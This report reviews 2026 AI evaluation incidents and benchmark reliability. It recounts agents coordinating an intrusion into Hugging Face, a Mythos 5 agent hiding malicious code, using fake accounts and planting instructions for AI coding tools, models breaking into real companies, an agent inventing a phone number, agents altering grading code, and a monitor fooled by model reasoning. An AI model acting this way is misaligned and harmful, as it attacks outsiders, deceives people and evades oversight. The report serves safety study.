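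But tests of separate agents would not have shown how the agents affected one another. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the board. Among 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

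The agents did respect some limits. One asked whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent dropped the idea, though a human attacker might well have sent the email.

OpenAI gave some agents a much larger reasoning budget than its public products allow, and found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to use the board. Tests with a small budget can therefore understate what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and scaffold of its public products.

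That last result suggests that customers' versions would behave much better than the July agents did, but it is less reassuring when many agents are running. If 700 of 20,000 agents joined an attack, a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven. Those seven might never find each other, but even one could do some damage.

### Whether the attack contradicts the June rating

The attack does not show that OpenAI was wrong to rate Sol below Critical. Sol's agents played a small part, and the one that ran code on a Hugging Face server was repeating an attack that another agent had already demonstrated. A model that fails to build a complete attack on a browser can still break into a company. Browsers are among the most heavily defended programs in common use, while the July agents could start with leaked credentials and choose among many connected systems.

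The research model is a harder case, and Sol's rating did not cover it. A model meets the second definition of Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the agents successfully attacked "hardened production environments". The July agents chose the target and devised the attack themselves, and nobody had asked them to attack a company.

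Whether the research model counts as Critical depends largely on how many agents count as "a model". The system card's definition does not specify how many copies may work together. If it covers groups, there is a strong case that the model is Critical. If it covers only one agent at a time, the July evidence does not settle the question, because nobody knows what one agent could have done without the board.

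The June announcement described the model that OpenAI planned to sell, but not the more dangerous setup it was already running, which used a different model, thousands of parallel agents and no hacking filters. A product's rating does not cover everything its developer runs internally, where an accident can harm outsiders just as easily.

### Limits of the investigation

Most of the detailed evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they noted. They also admitted that they considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators when making some drafting and editing decisions,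 though they stood by their findings.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read everything themselves, so they gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive. They found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but could not rule it out. The total counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the classifications of motives, which depend on Sol's interpretation of the transcripts.

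The agreement with OpenAI also limited what the investigators could ask. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The main source on those questions is OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI released it on 26 August with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The investigators published their own report the same day and had not checked OpenAI's.

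Nobody has explained why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July. The investigators suspect that something outside the test ended their runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. All 11 agents that Sol's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The damage to Hugging Face is therefore a lower bound on what the group could have done with more time.

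## What agents did when tests reached real people and systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to find their own way out of a closed test. Other agents reached real people and systems more easily in 2026, because testers had connected those agents to the internet on purpose or by mistake. In one planned experiment, an agent published an app in Apple's App Store with very little help. In several unplanned cases, agents attacked people and organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

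### An app in Apple's store

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for testing agents on long, messy tasks in the real world. In these evaluations, researchers run the agent only a few times, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, and read its logs closely. In the first test of their project, CRUX, they asked an agent to build and publish an iPhone app.

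The researchers mainly wanted to know whether an agent could get an app through Apple's submission process, so the app itself could be simple. The process involves security certificates, a public privacy policy, questionnaires and a review. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac, the accounts it needed and OpenClaw, a scaffold that can use a browser and keep working for days. In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, completed the forms and submitted it. Apple approved the app ten days later.

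People stepped in five times. Four of these were unavoidable, because either Apple's rules required a human or the scaffold had crashed. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it could not find login details that the researchers had already given it. After asking for help, it found a stored key and carried on.

The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. Nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to helper agents and shortened its notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400. Someone flooding the store with apps would not need to check so often, so $25 is the better estimate of the cost of each extra submission. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

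The agent also entered a made-up phone number on Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction, and Apple approved the app anyway. The researchers found this only when they reviewed the logs later. They had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking for one.

### Why a benchmark could miss this

Laboratory benchmarks are large sets of tasks that software grades automatically. Kapoor and colleagues give three reasons why these benchmarks can understate what agents can do, although they can also overstate it.

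Benchmarks can understate what agents can do, partly because long tasks are expensive to run. At $1,000 a task, running each of 500 tasks once would cost $500,000, so benchmark designers choose shorter tasks and smaller budgets. Staff also can't stand by during hundreds of runs to restart a crashed program or solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, so the benchmark records failures that have little to do with the agent's ability. Finally, benchmarks usually report average performance, but someone who wants early warning needs to know the best an agent can do under favourable conditions.

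One successful trial shows that the agent can publish an app, but not that it usually would. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on its only attempt, so with 95% confidence, one success rules out only success rates below 5%. The researchers made two practice runs but stopped both before submission. Apple also raised no substantive objections, so the trial did not test whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

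The verdict also depends on how the researchers classified each intervention. They blamed the crash on the scaffold, which they acknowledge was a judgement call. If they had blamed the agent, they would have reported two avoidable interventions instead of one. Apple's approval is weak evidence of quality, since the app has a sound switch that does nothing.

Such trials would be misleading if the project published only successes. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, describes a later experiment in the project that the agents did not pass.

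### The UK institute's July incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access because it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker, who would be online, could do with them. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in July 2026, in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, or otherwise outside the test's scope.

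| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, but these runs were not independent. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one agent's sustained effort, which affected other runs. One agent left messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left.

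In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, it chose the wrong target because an internet domain recorded in the test network matched the one in a real developer's email address. The agent concluded that infecting the developer's open-source projects would give it control of a machine in the test network. It then hid malicious code in a change it proposed to one of the projects.

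A student at the University of Texas at Dallas looked at the change and warned the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The agent altered the code, denied that anything was wrong and used a second fake account to vouch for the first. It planned to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated", according to a summary of its reasoning in the institute's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026). The agent also emailed developers under false names and hid instructions meant for their AI coding tools.

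The attack failed because people were careful. The student began to doubt his judgement after reading both accounts' replies, but ran the code on an isolated system and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the proposal. GitHub had also suspended one of the agent's accounts. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought several attempts had come close and that only human vigilance had stopped them. According to Digital Health Insights, the agent kept trying to manipulate people until it reached its token limit.

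### What went wrong in the set-up

The internet access and the missing filters were deliberate, but the institute also made mistakes. In some runs, it gave agents on the harder range the prompt for the easier one. This led them to wrongly conclude that they had to go beyond the task's intended scope to solve it.

That resembles the impossible tasks that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion, but it does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with the right instructions. Digital Health Insights reports that the institute could not confirm that the wrong prompt made the behaviour worse. The difficulty of the range may have been enough to cause it.

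The institute had no monitor designed to watch the agents as they worked. Its security team noticed a problem only when an alert flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the agent had been contacting real people for some time.

AISI and OpenAI give different accounts of what the agents had been told. AISI says it did not specifically instruct them to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. According to Country News, OpenAI says both of Sol's unapproved actions used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. The prompts may have differed between runs. If OpenAI is right, clearer instructions would not have been enough to stop Sol.

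Outside experts disagreed about what the incident meant. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell held people responsible: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers had chosen methods nobody had authorised, even though the developers had strong financial reasons to prevent this. Mitchell's explanation fits the attack itself, since human hackers also deceive people, but it fits the choice of victim less well. The institute had asked the agent to break into a simulated network, and a careful human tester would have checked before deceiving a stranger.

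### Anthropic's models on the wrong side of the fence

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 past test runs for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during capture-the-flag tasks. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in runs that the first search had missed. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, it found nothing else as serious.

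All four incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September describing how each model reacted to signs that its targets were real.

| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its targets |
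|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library, then entered a security company's database | As parts of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Attacked unrelated systems after its own target shut down | As a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's; downloaded user data and, in one run, deleted an account | As a real company that was part of the exercise |
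| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable | As part of the exercise |

The Opus 4.6 agent had tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

Anthropic's first search found such incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, compared with 1 in 12 at the British institute. The two rates measure different things, because Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have got online, while the institute gave all its agents access and set them hard ranges. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

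### Did the models know the targets were real?

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. The models had been misinformed, and their written reasoning often described the internet as simulated. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models claimed to believe.

Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system, but had stopped doing so once it was pursuing a plan.

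Second, the researchers edited what the model had just seen and restarted the run from chosen points. When they restarted it just before the model committed to publishing the package, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of restarts in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model continued about 45% of the time either way. Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of restarts.

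The other models had different problems. For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than whether the company was real. When the researchers questioned it at various points, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to enter the system 75% of the time. More proof that the company existed barely changed how often it acted against the site. A notice forbidding access cut that rate from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading without changing anything.

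The research model had looked like the encouraging case, because it stopped by itself. In July, Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models behave better. But when researchers replayed the moment at which it stopped, it did so within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions offered an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance that it would stop within 200 actions would be

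1 − 0.945²⁰ ≈ 68%

If the decisions were closely linked, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is nearer the truth.

Each restart in these experiments began partway through a run that was already going wrong, so the model may simply have continued the pattern. Other AI models graded most of the answers. The comparisons between edited and unedited runs are therefore more reliable than the individual percentages. The evidence from inside the models' networks also hinted that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic considers that evidence weak.

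### What real targets revealed

The simulated networks in these tests had no strangers. AISI had never before seen an agent direct social engineering at real people. A tester can write a program that plays a suspicious maintainer, but the result depends on how gullible the tester makes it. A real student who began to doubt a correct conclusion is better evidence that an agent can be persuasive, though he is only one person and wasn't persuaded in the end.

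Real networks also contain weak systems that nobody chose as targets. Anthropic's models got in through basic flaws such as weak passwords and pages that required no password. The research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets before it broke into one. If only one system in a thousand had such a flaw, a scan that large would include nine on average. A test with a single well-designed target measures whether the agent can defeat that target, but an attacker who doesn't care whom they hit only has to break into the weakest of thousands. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

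Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package within an hour. They probably all belonged to security companies that scan new software for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login details, a weakness the model had not looked for, and the model used them to enter the company's database. A simulation would have included this chain of events only if its designer had thought of it.

Public services gave the agents more tools, such as email accounts, file transfers and places to publish code, but also slowed them down. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to publish its package, but publishing it took more than 1,300 further actions. The library's sign-up process required an email address, many email providers required a phone number, and the model tried and failed to find the money for one. Apple's login checks and review queue also slowed the CRUX agent. A simulation without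 these obstacles may make an attack look easier than it is, so adding real services does not always increase an agent's score.

### When the model thinks it is a game

The break-ins show that the models could compromise real systems, whatever the models believed, because the malicious package ran on other people's machines. It is much harder to tell from the break-ins what the models would do outside a test.

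Anthropic built a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes accepted that the systems were real, but then decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

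If a model acts harmfully only when it thinks it is in a simulation, then

P(harm) = P(thinks it is simulated) × P(harm, given that it thinks so)

Suppose a model thinks so in 80% of test runs and 2% of ordinary jobs, and acts harmfully in half of those cases and no others. Its rate of harm would be 40% in the test and 1% in ordinary jobs, so quoting the test figure as the risk to customers would make that risk look 40 times as high as it is.

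However, the formula assumes that the model's belief controls its actions, and the restarts cast doubt on that for Mythos 5. Strong hints changed what it wrote about its surroundings but not what it did. Its stated belief may have been partly an excuse for continuing. Training could encourage this habit, because many training tasks really are simulations. In a small share of its training runs, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by writing that it was in a simulation.

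Recognising a test can also make a model behave better than it would elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being evaluated.

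Some direct evidence suggests that training helps. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain tasks that reward a model for accepting failure. It now calls removing those tasks a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of them scored an average of 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model scored 4.1. But these scores also come from simulations, so the lower one could also reflect a greater ability to recognise simulations.

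The CRUX researchers avoided part of this problem by telling their agent that it was in a test. They reasoned that concealment is becoming impractical, and that a published app proves the agent can publish one whether or not it knew it was being tested. Their argument holds for capability but not for propensity, because nobody can tell whether the agent would also have invented a phone number for an ordinary customer.

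A model's behaviour under a false belief still matters for misuse, because an attacker can tell a model that a real company is part of an exercise, as Anthropic accidentally did in its prompts. The Opus 4.7 runs suggest this could work even when the model realises the company exists.

### Making tests safer without making them useless

Anthropic believes that properly isolating the agents would have prevented its four incidents. But isolation also removes the strangers, neglected systems and public services that made these cases informative. AISI had allowed internet access because attackers have it.

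Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. Most of the rules make testing safer but somewhat less realistic.

| Control | Harm it prevents | What it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default | Contact with outsiders | Use of real people and services |
| A list of permitted targets and actions | Attacks on the wrong organisation | Routes that a criminal would take anyway |
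| A check that the task is solvable | Searches for a way around an impossible task | Behaviour when the agent is stuck |
| A live monitor that ends the run | Damage in progress | Whether the attack would have worked |

The rules also require testers to have the model look for ways out of its isolated environment before the real test starts. Testers should also state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to dismiss what it sees.

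Instructions alone are unlikely to be enough to keep agents to their permitted targets. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic's researchers reminded it of its permitted targets just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when they gave the reminder three turns earlier. A clear way to quit may help more. When the instructions allowed the research model to quit without penalty, it always abandoned its task within four turns of losing its target. However, this option might lead an agent to give up too soon on a hard but solvable task and lower its score.

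One of Anthropic's existing monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In the research model's case, however, the reasoning revealed the harm, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident without it. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught both cases. Anthropic's new live monitors, which block actions before they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in the company's tests.

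AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design, and could resume most of its work. Anthropic's rules still permit internet access for tests that need it, if testers can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted scope.

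When a monitor ends a run early, testers face a scoring problem like the one METR faced with cheating. They can report these runs separately, along with how far the agent got.

Testers can get permission to use real targets, as Lin and colleagues did for a university network. Permission is harder to get for tests of deception, because people who know an agent may try to fool them will be more suspicious than usual. Testers could ask volunteers to agree to an attempt to fool them at some point over several months, without telling them when or how.

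## When tests predict too much

Scores on controlled tests can also exceed what AI achieves in ordinary use. By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on written biology tests, but novices who used them in a real laboratory completed a core set of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. People who reviewed software and research produced by AI found similar gaps.

### Novices in a real laboratory

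In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly split 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Both could use search engines, YouTube and other online resources. One could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety software that normally blocks dangerous questions.

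All participants first took a four-hour course in using language models. They then worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The middle three model the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

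| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Cell growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cell growing, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models probably helped a little. People who had them got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

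The main comparison is not strong evidence either, because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

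### Why the models' knowledge did not carry over

The written tests measured what a model knows. The trial measured how much a novice gains from having the model:

gain = P(success | model and internet) − P(success | internet)

A model can score very well on a written test and still add little, either because the internet already supplies the same help or because novices can't use the model's answers. Both probably happened. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description.

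In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models sent in their first orders sooner, but ordered the right materials about as often as people without them. An expert might have noticed the mistakes. Test questions also use technical terms that a novice may not know how to ask about.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that more skilled users might have gained more from the models. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. But participants who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

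The trial was easier than a real attempt to make a dangerous virus in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, but they barred participants from studying outside the sessions, something a determined person would certainly do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders that advised on the design, but the funders had no authority over it.

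### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

METR (2026) compared maintainers' verdicts on AI-written code with those of the automatic grader for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The grader counts a solution as correct if the code passes a set of tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

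Reviewers are sometimes inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know which solutions came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted would score 50%.

On the adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concluded that, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests.

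Some of the rejected code worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Other solutions broke something else or did not fix the problem, so the automatic tests had missed real faults. METR also found signs that acceptance was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this difference largely disappears when the comparison includes only models that led the field when they were released.

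METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each agent submitted its work once and never saw the reviewer's comments, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults. The code as submitted was less useful than the benchmark scores implied, but the same models might have more of their code accepted if they had a reviewer's help.

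### Whether AI saves developers time

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran an earlier trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They studied 16 developers completing 246 tasks on projects the developers had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

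The developers expected to take 24% less time with AI, and afterwards believed they had taken 20% less, but they had actually taken 19% more. Many experts had also expected a benefit, because the leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified.

That slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In February, METR (2026) reported a later study with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, perhaps by much more than these estimates.

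The figures may be too low because some developers and tasks never entered the experiment. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 25% overall. If the developer enters only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, to avoid doing the others by hand, the experiment will measure no saving. Many developers also run several agents at once, as METR (2026) points out in a progress report, so time per task is no longer a good measure of how much they get done.

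Asking people directly avoids these problems, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group studied, possibly because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial. METR suspects that the highest estimates are exaggerated.

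### Epoch AI's attempts to replace its own staff

Epoch AI has graded models on the work its own employees do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which staff marked the models' work against the criteria they would apply to a colleague's. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The round covered six models and 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

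In November, Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six newer models met the standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models matched the standard for a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

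A high average can coexist with no finished work, because a single serious fault may make a piece unusable. Suppose that a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

On these assumptions, a few rounds of improvement could take the models from almost never finishing a task to usually finishing it. The change would come later if the models kept failing the same hard criteria. Hong, Burnham and Bye suspect the models do better on easier criteria.

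In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Human testers have made the same mistake. In the November tasks, models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which means they will have trouble improving it.

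No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Before the October results, it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always make models look far from replacing anyone.

### How a score becomes too high

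Kapoor and colleagues trace some overestimates to how developers train models. Tasks that can be graded automatically are useful for training as well as testing, and some software platforms are used for both. A model can therefore become very good at tasks that resemble its training exercises without improving as much at other work. It may also learn habits that help only on tests, such as guessing whenever it is unsure, which will raise its score on a multiple-choice medical exam but could harm a patient.

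Test questions, or close paraphrases of them, can also end up in developers' training data. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives this contamination as one reason the company stopped trusting SWE-bench Verified. Agents with internet access can look up answers during the test, and Kirgis and colleagues cite browsing agents that went straight to their benchmark's published dataset.

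Some agents take shortcuts on tests. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents copied a later fix from a project's version history, wrote programs that always returned the expected answer, or altered the grading code to report success. A reviewer can find these shortcuts in the agents' logs but not from the score alone.

Faulty tasks can raise or lower scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified but has since withdrawn that recommendation. It estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that incomplete solutions pass, while others require details that the instructions never mention, so correct solutions fail.

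If a model always passes a share *e* of the tasks because they are too easy or their answers have leaked, always fails a share *u* because they are unfair, and solves the rest with probability *p*, its score is

*S* = *e* + (1 − *e* − *u*) × *p*

With *e* = 10% and *u* = 20%, the errors help weak models and hurt strong ones:

| True success rate (*p*) | Measured score (*S*) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 24% |
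| 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 73% |

The score is too high whenever *p* is below *e*/(*e* + *u*), which is one-third in this example. On SWE-Bench Pro, a real benchmark, leading models have scored 80.3% even though only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes could be due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses or leaked answers.

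Tests are also easier than real work because their instructions are clearer. A benchmark task usually states what the solution must do, while a project's maintainers or a company's managers may expect a newcomer to learn their standards from examples. At Epoch AI, models did better on well-defined coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

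### Networks with nobody defending them

Hacking tests can overestimate an agent's chances of success if nobody in the test tries to stop it. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest test range, Zero Energy, had no security team, and the institute claimed only that GPT-5.6 Sol could attack weakly defended networks.

Defenders matter most in long attacks because they have many chances to notice something. If they have a probability *d* of detecting and removing the agent at each of *m* steps, its chance of getting through all the steps is

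(1 − *d*)^*m*

Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as on the institute's simulated company network, and *d* is 5%. An agent that always succeeds on an undefended network would then succeed about 19% of the time. With a 1% chance of detection at each step, it would succeed about 72% of the time.

In practice, *d* is often low. In Pentagon tests, operators overlooked intruders who made no effort to hide, and at Hugging Face the agents gained administrator-level access before the security team shut them out. Agents in undefended tests also have no reason to be careful, so their noisy behaviour may exaggerate how easily defenders would catch them. A range with a live security team would measure *d* directly, although the result would depend on how good the team was.

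### Whether the two kinds of error conflict

Most of these results are compatible with the evidence that tests underestimate agents, because the two concern different uses of AI. METR's acceptance rate and Epoch AI's scores describe the average quality of work an agent hands in by itself, while estimates of the danger from hacking concern the best result a well-equipped attacker can get.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a test in which agents do real freelance projects, such as animation and architecture, and human judges decide whether the work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Import AI (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reached that standard on 16.1% of the projects in July. A client who gave it every project would get work below that standard about five times out of six, but a client who could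 tell the good work from the bad could still use the rest, about one project in six.

The user's skill matters for the same reason. The hackers in Anthropic's espionage case knew enough to discard Claude's false claims, while novices in the biology trial could not reliably spot a wrong DNA sequence. Results for one kind of user may therefore not hold for another. Neither the trial nor the hacking campaign shows what a model could do in a laboratory under its own control.

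Much of the remaining difference comes from how easily the work can be checked. A hacking agent can tell when it has succeeded, but an agent has no comparable signal that it has chosen a good research question or made a readable chart. It also had none for the medical answers that extra computing barely improved. GPT-6.2 Astra finished the institute's hardest range in about a third of the time its predecessor needed, but it averaged 65% at Epoch AI, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October. The Epoch AI comparison is rough because the tasks or the marking may have changed between rounds.

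This distinction has exceptions. The code that METR's maintainers rejected had passed an automatic check, but the check was too narrow to cover everything they cared about. Conversely, an agent published an app through Apple's review process, even though the task was messy and had no automatic grader.

Several developers added safeguards against biological risks in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. But the trial suggests that the models of that summer gave only modest help. The safeguards may still have been justified. The upper end of the trial's interval allows a 2.6-fold increase in success on a typical task, and the developers had to decide before these results were available. They also had to consider people with more skill than the trial's participants.

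### Results that newer models may have overtaken

Many of these findings describe old models. Participants in the biology trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and received their newest one, Claude Opus 4.1, four days before the trial ended. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which were the main technical weakness in the trial. Hong and colleagues also expect novices to get better at using the models. But better models might not replace practice with the equipment, so only another laboratory trial can show how much the benefit has grown.

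METR's reviewers assessed no code from models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the developers in the 2025 slowdown study used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's November results are the most current, but they may also soon be out of date. When the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025, the best agent reached a professional standard on 2.5% of projects, and the record rose more than sixfold over the next nine months.
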